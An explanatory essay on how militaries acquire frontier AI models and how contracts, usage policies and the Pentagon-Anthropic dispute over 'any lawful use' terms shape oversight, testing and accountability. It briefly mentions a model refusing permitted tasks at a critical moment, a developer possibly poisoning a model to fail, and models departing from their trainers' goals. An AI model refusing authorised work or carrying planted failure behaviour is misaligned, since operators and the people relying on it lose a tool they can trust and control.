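# How the way militaries acquire frontier AI shapes its safety

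## Four ways a military obtains a general-purpose AI model

General-purpose AI models can perform many kinds of task, from summarising documents and writing software to carrying out multi-step work with little supervision. Private companies make nearly all frontier models, which are the most capable models of their time. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes the models behind ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini and xAI makes Grok. These companies built their models for the general public, but US defense and intelligence agencies have also used them since 2024, for work ranging from logistics to intelligence analysis.

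A military can obtain a general-purpose AI model through four legal and organisational routes, or acquisition channels. In defense contracting, it pays a company under a negotiated agreement to supply and adapt a model. In commercial licensing, it uses a company's existing product on the company's terms. In a government laboratory, the state builds, adapts or runs a model with its own staff and computers. Under civil-military fusion, the state directs civilian firms, universities and research toward military use. The channel matters for safety because it largely determines who holds the model, who may restrict its use, who tests it, who may look for its faults and who is accountable for harm.

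### Why a model is unlike a weapon

A military that buys a missile normally starts with a specification. The manufacturer builds to it, and testers check the missile against it. A general-purpose model, however, is trained for the public, and the military works out afterwards what to use it for. Nobody, including the developer, can list everything the model will do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

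A model also keeps changing after the sale, and an update can alter its behaviour in ways the buyer did not ask for. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that xAI won its Pentagon contract soon after an update to Grok had led the chatbot to produce racist and antisemitic comments. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the term "supplier boundary control" for the wider risk that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service will change what a military can in practice decide to do. Combat aircraft also depend on their makers for software and parts, so the difference between weapons and AI models here is one of degree. But an aircraft maker designs for air forces, while a frontier developer makes most of its design choices with hundreds of millions of civilian users in mind.

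The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) has less leverage over these companies than its budget suggests. It spent nearly $400 billion on contracts in fiscal year 2019. But *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports that it plays a smaller part in the AI market than in the markets for other defense technologies, and that the leading AI firms have not traditionally worked with it. Some of these firms had ethical objections to military work, and two of the largest wrote those objections into company policy.

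### Company bans on military work, and their removal

In 2018 Google was supplying the Pentagon with AI that analysed drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April, and dozens resigned in May, according to Kelleher (2018) in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and within days it published AI principles promising not to design or deploy weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, or surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms. Google could still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, from CBS News, observed that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai,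 did not specify how anyone would hold the company to its promises. Maven continued without Google, and the Maven Smart System, which the data-analytics company Palantir supplies, is now one of the places where US forces use frontier models.

OpenAI's ban was wider. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited customers from using its models for "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) that the rewritten policy kept a rule against harming people, with weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned military use. A spokesperson said that OpenAI wanted to pursue national security work that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, thought the change was larger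 than that suggested, because the old policy disallowed military use outright while the new one emphasised compliance with the law, which permits a good deal of warfare.

Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, as Fortune reported in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In *Responsible AI*, Google gave three reasons: AI had become a general-purpose technology, countries were competing to lead in it, and companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. It kept a commitment to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

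On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI had lifted its ban 18 months earlier and Google five months earlier, each by rewriting a web page without needing anyone's consent. This is a reason not to rely on a developer's public pledge alone, since a limit in a signed contract is at least harder for one side to drop.

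### The four channels in practice

**Defense contracting.** The US military can buy under its ordinary procurement rules or through an other transaction agreement, a contract for prototypes that is exempt from most of those rules. Anthropic's July 2025 award was a two-year other transaction agreement, under which the company planned to develop prototypes and fine-tune them (train them further) on Pentagon data. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that the contract documents provide for close collaboration, including exchanges of briefings and, in OpenAI's case, company engineers working inside the military.

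Whoever holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model and alter it. After the 2025 awards, Jack Shanahan, a former head of AI at the Pentagon, told DefenseScoop that he would have liked more information on whether the vendors had supplied their models' weights. Holding the weights does not by itself give a military the legal right to change the model. The Pentagon needs to modify and upgrade its AI systems, but Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the Pentagon's strategy for acquiring the intellectual property rights to do so as conflicted.

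In **commercial licensing**, the military buys access to a product already on sale, either directly or through a cloud company or an integrator, a firm that builds other companies' software into its own systems. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, for example, offers commercial models for unclassified work. According to DefenseScoop (2026), more than 1.3 million personnel used it in its first five months. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini there in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The platform does not fit this category perfectly, because the Pentagon has pressed vendors to replace their standard terms with its own.

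What the military receives can also differ considerably from what the public buys. The Pentagon credits GenAI.mil with cutting many tasks from months to days, DW reported. But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites a US official who said that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home did the work of four hours on government systems. Neither statement is a measurement, but the official specifically complained that the government platform lacked the connections to email and other software that made the home version productive.

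A military can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. It then needs no continuing relationship with the developer. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that nobody can recall such a model after release, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that they can run it where no one is monitoring.

**Government laboratories.** A state that trains its own model holds the weights, chooses the tests and is not bound by a vendor's terms. However, AI companies have announced data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and few state bodies could match that spending. A government laboratory may therefore start from a model that someone else made. In July 2025 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does research on US nuclear weapons, arranged to give more than 10,000 staff access to Claude, a model supplied by the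 company Anthropic.

**Civil-military fusion.** This route is defined by a standing state policy, which may or may not lead to a purchase. The main example is China, where the policy is usually called military-civil fusion. A model can reach the armed forces through a company, a university or a joint research project, any of which may hold the weights. A firm subject to such a policy has less room to set its own conditions than a vendor that can refuse a sale.

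The table gives the typical arrangement in each channel, though individual deals depart from it. A classified network (first row) is a government computer system for secret information, with no link to the public internet and usually none to the vendor.

| Channel | Who holds the weights | Who pays | Who adapts the model | Whose computers | Whose rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contracting | The developer; a copy may run on a classified network beyond its reach | The military, under a negotiated agreement | The developer and the military together | Government systems or an approved cloud | The negotiated contract |
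| Commercial licensing | The developer or its cloud partner; for open-weight models, anyone who downloads them | The military, directly or through an integrator; open-weight downloads are often free | Mostly the developer; for open-weight models, the user | The vendor's or partner's cloud; for open-weight models, the user's own | The developer's usage policy or licence, unless the buyer negotiates changes |
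| Government laboratory | The state, if it built the model or obtained a copy | The state | Laboratory staff | The state's | Internal state rules, plus the licence of any outside model |
| Civil-military fusion | A firm, a university or a military body | The state, firms or both | Civilian and military researchers | Civilian or military | State policy and law |

The last column omits general AI legislation because such laws can exclude the military. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes defense entirely, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Where a law excludes the military, safety depends more on contracts and internal rules.

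### One model through several channels

The US government has obtained Claude through a mix of channels. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) reports that Anthropic joined with Palantir and Amazon Web Services in November 2024 to offer the model to intelligence and defense agencies. The agencies used Claude through a Palantir system accredited at Impact Level 6, which covers secret information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, also through partners' platforms. Anthropic and the Pentagon reached a direct agreement only in July 2025. A month later Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, announced a deal to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches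 of government.

Anthropic's usage policy also applied on the partner platforms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The version for the Pentagon's platform partners was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* describes the restrictions as an addendum to the company's general policy, so they began as a vendor's licence terms.

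The terms of use came under negotiation in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked for terms permitting all lawful uses on GenAI.mil. The dispute that followed ended with Anthropic barred from military contracts, and an appeals court upheld the ban in September 2026, as reported in Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### Five practices that depend on the channel

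*Evaluation* is systematic testing of what a model can do, how reliably it does it and how it fails. It is easy to confuse with security approval, which concerns how well a service protects its users' data. A secure service can still give a wrong answer about what a satellite image contains. Claude's federal certification for sensitive but unclassified work, received in June 2025, concerned the security of the cloud service. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT likewise went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified use.

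*Usage policies* restrict the customer through a contract, whereas a refusal occurs when the model declines a request because of how its developer trained it or filtered its output. A military's contract may therefore permit a task that the model refuses, or prohibit one that it would perform. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency had been using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

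Details of military AI deals are kept secret for commercial as well as military reasons. The Intercept had to sue to obtain about 400 pages of paperwork on the 2025 awards, and the government had blacked out some parts to protect military secrets and others to protect corporate confidentiality.

*Red-teaming* means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults before an adversary exploits them or they cause an accident. It requires access to the system. Anyone with a subscription can probe the public version of Claude or ChatGPT, but only people with clearance and permission can test a model on a classified network. Findings from the public version may not carry over, because the military often runs a different version. Claude Gov, for example, lacks the commercial model's ability to intervene when it detects harmful activity.

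*Accountability* is the duty to explain a failure, correct it and bear the consequences. A single military deployment can involve a developer, an integrator, a cloud company and a commander. Each knows only part of what happened, and legislators know even less. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, July 2026) complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no meaningful details of the testing and safeguards meant to prevent mistakes or misuse.

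## The case for letting the military buyer set the limits

The Pentagon holds that the law and its own rules should limit what the armed forces do with an AI model, and that the model's maker should not add its own limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this view policy on 9 January 2026, in an AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Emil Michael, the under secretary who has run the Pentagon's AI work since August 2025, explained the reasons for the policy over the next two months, as talks with Anthropic broke down.

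### Who answers for the use of force

Michael's main argument is that it is undemocratic for a company to add its own conditions to those set by law. Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write the detailed regulations and the military complies. In his view, a company that adds further conditions is making public policy without having been elected, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* quotes him calling this "not democratic". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’* reports that he still wanted guardrails, provided that developers tuned them for lawful military work.

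The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump administration officials, filed the only outside brief for the government in Anthropic's appeal. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) argued that decisions about war belong to constitutionally accountable officials, not chief executives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

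This argument has considerable force because voters can remove a president, Congress can withhold money and a military court can try an officer, while a developer's managers answer to none of them for how a war goes. A commander who must answer for a strike also has a fair claim to choose among lawful tools. However, this accountability works only if Congress, the courts and voters know what the military does with its models, and much of that is secret. A vendor's limit also withholds only one product, and the Pentagon can buy another if one exists, so the limit is not quite a veto over policy.

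### A refusal in the middle of an operation

Until early 2026, Claude was the only frontier model the Pentagon had authorised for classified work. In January, after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Michael, quoted in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), feared that the software might fail or "some refusal" might occur in the next such operation, leaving troops at risk. He took this concern to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on a single supplier.

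Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic had implied it might withdraw the software if it disliked how the military used it. Anthropic called that account false. The company also said, according to SecurityWeek, that it had never objected to particular military operations. Its limits were purely contractual, so it could hardly have stopped a raid by invoking them.

The more serious danger is that a model's training can cause it to refuse a task at a bad moment, even if the contract permits the task and the company has not decided to block it. Michael also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it fail. Thayer argued that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical tool creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. These concerns are reasonable, but a clause permitting every lawful use would not remove them. The Pentagon would still have to test for unwanted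 refusals and have someone retrain the model to remove them.

Michael's account of the negotiations is a better argument for the clause. On taking over, he found 25 pages of things the Pentagon could not do with Claude, including planning strikes. He then spent three months putting scenarios to Anthropic. In one, hundreds of drones descended on a sleeping base, and only an automated laser could respond in time. In another, a hypersonic missile attack left 90 seconds to act. By his account, Anthropic granted an exception for the drones and might have allowed one for the missiles, but wanted a call each time a new need arose. Anthropic called this description "patently false".

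Michael argued that nobody can foresee every exception that a department of three million people will need. That argument is persuasive against a long list of prohibitions, but less so against the two limits over which the talks finally failed, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, because two limits are easier to interpret in advance than 25 pages of them. His remedy for dependence on one vendor was to sign up several on identical terms, so that the military could switch if one failed.

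### From prototype to classified network

The Pentagon made its July 2025 awards through other transaction agreements, which are legally neither procurement contracts nor grants. They are therefore exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main body of purchasing rules, and from the Pentagon's supplement to it. They are also exempt from statutes that require full and open competition, certified cost data from suppliers, government accounting standards and standard government rights in inventions made at public expense. Losing bidders have fewer ways to protest. Criminal law and security rules still apply. Congress created the exemption to attract companies that would not accept ordinary defense contracting.

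In a typical deal, the Pentagon describes a problem, invites proposals and negotiates with the companies it chooses. Because few standard clauses apply, the two sides must negotiate almost everything, including who owns the data and which uses the contract forbids. Amendments can add tasks and money while the company builds its prototype. If the original award was competitive and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can generally give the same company a production contract without another competition. A trial system can therefore enter daily use on terms that few outsiders have seen.

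The Pentagon may pay up to $200 million under each of its agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but that sum is not guaranteed. According to contract papers obtained by The Intercept, the companies must build prototypes for uses that include warfighting, logistics and intelligence. They also provide their best models, brief officials on how those models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting it. In return, the Pentagon may give them test datasets and briefings on missions and threats, so that they can consider military needs when developing and releasing their technology.

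Company engineers and policy experts also join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, where participants talk or play through simulations of real situations. Google agreed to lead seminars on responsible AI. All four companies must supply "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers their next models may bring.

This last duty fits poorly with the Pentagon's wider position, because the Pentagon denies vendors any say over limits while relying on them to explain the dangers that might call for limits. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that such self-reporting is a conflict of interest and that the companies' forecasts so far have included little evidence. The Pentagon should ask the developers, who know their models best, but their forecasts can't replace an independent assessment.

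Later versions of the agreements added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions before releasing the documents. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out while negotiating these amendments, which would have extended the work to classified networks. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 allows the company's engineers to work in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations. It also has a section on "System Oversight", but the public can read only its title. The documents released on Google and xAI contain no such section, although the government had not yet released their classified-network agreements.

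On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks (Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). The eight are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which the Pentagon added a few hours after the others (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI, as the Office of Senator Warren noted. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6 and the more restricted Impact Level 7, for what the Pentagon calls "lawful operational use".

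The Pentagon described the agreements as a way to avoid dependence on any one vendor. But the eight signatories do not all offer interchangeable models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are important here largely as cloud providers, and NVIDIA is mainly a chipmaker. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. If it has not, its freedom to set terms still depends partly on how badly it needs a particular seller.

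### How the "any lawful use" clause enters a contract

Federal purchasing rules have long required agencies to buy commercial software under the licence the vendor offers the public, as long as that licence is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. A developer's usage policy can therefore enter a government contract without anyone negotiating it. In his January memorandum, Hegseth tried to reverse that default by giving the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In February, Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not yet published the wording.

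An order to officials does not change an agreement that a company has already signed, so the Pentagon must persuade the company to accept an amendment or insist on the clause in the next deal. Anthropic refused the standard. OpenAI accepted it while announcing that its agreement also contained limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to OODA Loop's *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*.

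President Trump added a requirement on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). National security agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system their missions depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. Companies already lack a contractual ground for objecting to a use under the "any lawful use" clause, and Trump's requirement would also leave them without the means to act on an objection.

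How much either changes depends on the contract's wording. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told Breaking Defense (2026) that she was waiting to see how the new termination policy would be written into an actual clause. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, likewise said that the outcome "depends on the contract you write". Selling AI to the US government also need not involve such a broad permission. The General Services Administration drafted a clause for civilian purchases that licensed AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose", but dropped that licence from its June 2026 version, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

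The Pentagon also wants influence over how models behave. Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" and made them a primary criterion for purchases, arguing that ideological tuning can distort a model's answers. In October 2026 the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance for carrying out Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

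Some of these demands are hard to meet together. Hegseth wants the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Trump's memorandum requires the government to approve material modifications to the systems it depends on and test them rigorously. A month is a short time for doing that with a general-purpose model. Hegseth's memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and he openly accepted the tradeoff, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

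### The rules the Pentagon relies on

Michael's case depends on the military's existing rules being good enough. The main one for weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2023 to replace a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those who authorise or operate such weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

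The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some systems, including supervised ones that defend a base against sudden or overwhelming attack by striking objects such as missiles or drones. Michael's drone-swarm scenario closely resembles the cases this exemption covers, which supports his claim that the military had already thought about them.

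The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though, and it lets officials decide what counts as "appropriate". The 2023 rewrite lengthened it from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group. But it imposed no major new limits on developing such weapons, as Breaking Defense reported. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive. Nine months after the rewrite, the Pentagon still said little about its senior reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

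Military lawyers must separately review every new weapon before the Pentagon acquires or fields it. They ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is by nature indiscriminate, and whether any treaty or other rule specifically prohibits it. The Pentagon can waive the directive's senior review in urgent cases, but not the legal review.

Both safeguards apply to weapons, which limits their use for frontier models. A language model that ranks possible targets for a human to approve may not count as an autonomous weapon, or as a weapon at all, even if the human approves nearly everything it suggests. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would bring far more of the military's AI software under the directive.

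The directive's future is uncertain. Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update it, and required annual reviews after that. Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a hasty revision, asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise human judgment over force (Gallego 2026). In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending and observed that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

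These rules are also easier to change than Michael's appeal to Congress might suggest. The directive is internal policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote. Hegseth's memorandum set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements not set by statute. Trump's memorandum replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with guidance that listed prohibited uses. A company that accepts "any lawful use" is therefore agreeing to whatever the law and the Pentagon's rules allow when it signs and whatever they allow later.

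### Whether "lawful" is a sufficient limit

Critics object that legality is a low standard where the law is older than the technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) gives the example of commercial data, where an agency may lawfully buy many separate datasets about Americans. Until recently, the labour of reading and combining them limited what the agency could learn. A capable model can connect them with little labour and infer people's habits, associates and intentions, so that lawful purchases amount to surveillance on a scale that legislators never considered.

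Reliability raises a similar problem, because the law of war governs what a commander may attack but sets no accuracy threshold that a language model must meet before a commander relies on its advice. Relying on a model can therefore be lawful even when it is reckless. The Federation says that AI companies lack mature methods for testing their models in high-stakes national security work.

On surveillance, Michael told Pirate Wires that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale, so they had little standing to object when the Pentagon used similar data. He also said that domestic surveillance was the job of agencies such as the FBI, not the military. Neither reply is very strong, because a company that scrapes the internet cannot arrest anyone, and the Pentagon includes the National Security Agency, one of the world's largest surveillance organisations.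 A contractual ban on mass domestic surveillance would also hardly restrict a military that does not want to conduct it, although Michael could answer that the vendor would then have a say in what the ban covers.

*In Claude We Trust?*, from the America First Policy Institute, has the better answer. It argues that a company worried about the government's legal power to conduct mass surveillance should take the matter to Congress instead of fighting over a contract. A statute would bind every agency and every supplier, whereas a contract covers one company's product, and the next supplier may ask for less. The Federation itself accepts that company "red lines" are mostly signalling unless enforceable safeguards back them.

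But those who give this answer concede that the law may have a gap, and the answer offers no protection while Congress considers whether to fill it. Trump's memorandum says that AI use must respect the Constitution and privacy law, but EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed this as lip service. The memorandum also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court. Until Congress acts, the government's lawyers will usually be the first to decide what "lawful" permits, and on a classified network they may be the only ones who know the question has come up.

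## The case for letting the developer keep some limits

Anthropic agrees with the Pentagon that the military, not a company, makes military decisions. But it holds that a developer may decline to supply its model for a few uses, even lawful ones, if the model is likely to fail at them or the law has not kept up with what AI can do. Anthropic's chief executive defended this position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) on 26 February, the day before the Pentagon's deadline for accepting "all lawful uses". He refused to drop two prohibitions, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass domestic surveillance.

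Some of his reasons concern what Claude can do reliably, and others concern what a democracy should allow. Tests could show whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, but not whether a government should be free to conduct mass surveillance of its own citizens.

### The reliability argument

Amodei used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved. He called the partially autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine vital to the defense of democracy, and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he objected that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power them, so using them this way would put troops and civilians at risk. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

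The argument depends on the developer knowing something the buyer doesn't. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that language models can depart from their trainers' goals or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data. It also treated it as undisputed that this risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. On 15 January 2026 Amodei told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, in an email that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

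This is a sensible division of labour, but Anthropic's evidence was weaker than it might sound. Anthropic told the court in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. The lack of testing is a good reason not to vouch for Claude in these uses, but it also means that Anthropic was relying on its general knowledge of how Claude goes wrong rather than on trials of Claude in a weapon.

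The Pentagon is better able to run such trials because it has the test ranges, sensor data and trained operators. It also evaluates each new Claude model before using it, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those evaluations. Joint testing would have combined the Pentagon's knowledge with Anthropic's, so the research offer was probably the most useful part of Anthropic's position.

A limit that rests on reliability should also end when the model becomes reliable. Amodei was careful to say that frontier systems fall short "today," but in his statement he named no test or score that would satisfy him. Frontier models have improved considerably since February 2026. Without an agreed test, the Pentagon cannot know what would lift the prohibition, and outsiders cannot tell whether the reason for it still holds.

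### The values argument

Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not yet caught up with AI. His example, which the Federation of American Scientists also raised, was commercial data. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model can combine them.

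Two civil-liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), supported this account of the law in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and the attached brief to the appeals court. They argued that no US statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. They also argued that intelligence agencies read the constitutional protections for such data narrowly, and that the means of enforcing existing protections are weak.

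Amodei warned Michael by email that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better testing could reduce that risk, but his main objection would be even stronger if Claude worked perfectly, because a more reliable model is a better tool for surveillance.

Anthropic's technical knowledge therefore carries less weight on this question. The company can explain what a model can do with bulk data, but it has no special authority on how much privacy Americans should have. Like any supplier, it is free to turn down a sale. Anthropic told the district court that removing its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That is a good reason for Anthropic to refuse, but it gives the public no particular reason to adopt the company's view of surveillance.

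### How a usage policy reaches a military user

A developer's limits bind a military only if a contract or licence imposes them. The three main forms of commercial licensing are hosted access, resale and open-weight download, and the developer's usage policy reaches the military differently in each.

With hosted access, the customer sends requests to a model running on the developer's or a cloud partner's computers, and must follow the developer's usage policy as a condition of access. Anthropic's commercial terms in April 2024 incorporated the policy by reference, allowed the company to update it, and required customers to make reasonable efforts to hold their own users to it. A military office that built a planning tool on such a service would have to try to keep the tool's users within the policy, even if those users had never dealt with Anthropic.

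Resale puts another company between the developer and the military. Carahsoft, which resells software to the US government, has offered Claude to federal agencies under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. An agency orders from Carahsoft, but its agreement to these terms is with Anthropic. The terms require the agency to follow Anthropic's usage policy and answer reasonable requests for information about its compliance. The agency must also judge whether Claude's output suits the task and whether a person should review it.

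These terms give the government more protection than an ordinary customer would get. A change to Anthropic's usage policy does not affect an agency's current order unless the agency buys more services during that order. An agency that considers the change material can negotiate over it. Anthropic may end or suspend access if an agency breaks the terms, but only as federal law permits. It must also keep fulfilling the contract during a formal dispute and comply with the decisions of the government's contracting officer. These terms would make it hard for a vendor to cut off a federal customer arbitrarily, although they allow a temporary suspension if the service is at risk or under attack.

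An integrator such as Palantir can also resell the model as part of its own product. The companies running the Pentagon's platforms agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, and the military used Claude under those companies' contracts. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael himself referred to the terms in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". The military may therefore be bound by a limit that its own officials never negotiated. The Pentagon first insisted on being allowed all lawful uses in September 2025, after using Claude Gov through such platforms for about six months.

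An open-weight model's usage policy comes with its licence. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under a licence that has prohibited military use, warfare and espionage. A user accepts the licence by downloading or using the model, then runs it on computers that Meta may know nothing about. Meta can sue someone who breaks the licence if it finds out and a court has jurisdiction, but it cannot take the weights back.

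### Looser terms for national-security customers

In November 2024 Meta exempted US defense and national security agencies, and contractors working with them, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, from its ban on military use of its Llama models. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had used an early Llama model to build a chatbot for military purposes, which Meta called unauthorised. The ban had therefore restrained American contractors with lawyers and reputations to protect, but not the Chinese researchers. The exemption removed the restraint on the contractors and could not stop the Chinese researchers from using their copies.

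Anthropic loosened its terms through individual contracts. Its *Usage Policy* lets Anthropic tailor restrictions to the public mission and legal powers of certain government customers, if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. The version that applied on the Pentagon's platforms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Allowing offensive cyber operations is a large concession, because Anthropic prohibits ordinary customers from using Claude to maliciously compromise computers and networks.

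Anthropic also trained Claude Gov to handle classified material that the standard version might refuse, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). During the negotiations that began in autumn 2025, the company agreed to give up all its remaining restrictions except the two prohibitions.

Amodei has summed up his approach as supporting national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to Scientific American. This principle explains the prohibition on mass surveillance well, but it is less helpful with offensive hacking or targeting, where democracies and autocracies may use the same methods against different people.

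Some critics think Anthropic conceded too much. In March 2026 several human-rights groups filed a brief in Anthropic's case that supported neither side. They pointed out that a ban on fully autonomous weapons leaves out semi-autonomous targeting, in which a model recommends targets and a person approves them. This gap is serious because language models are currently more likely to help people choose targets than to fire weapons on their own. Michael De Dora of Access Now, a digital-rights group, said in the Center for Constitutional Rights' announcement that neither a technology company nor the Pentagon gets to define for itself what is safe or lawful in AI-assisted targeting.

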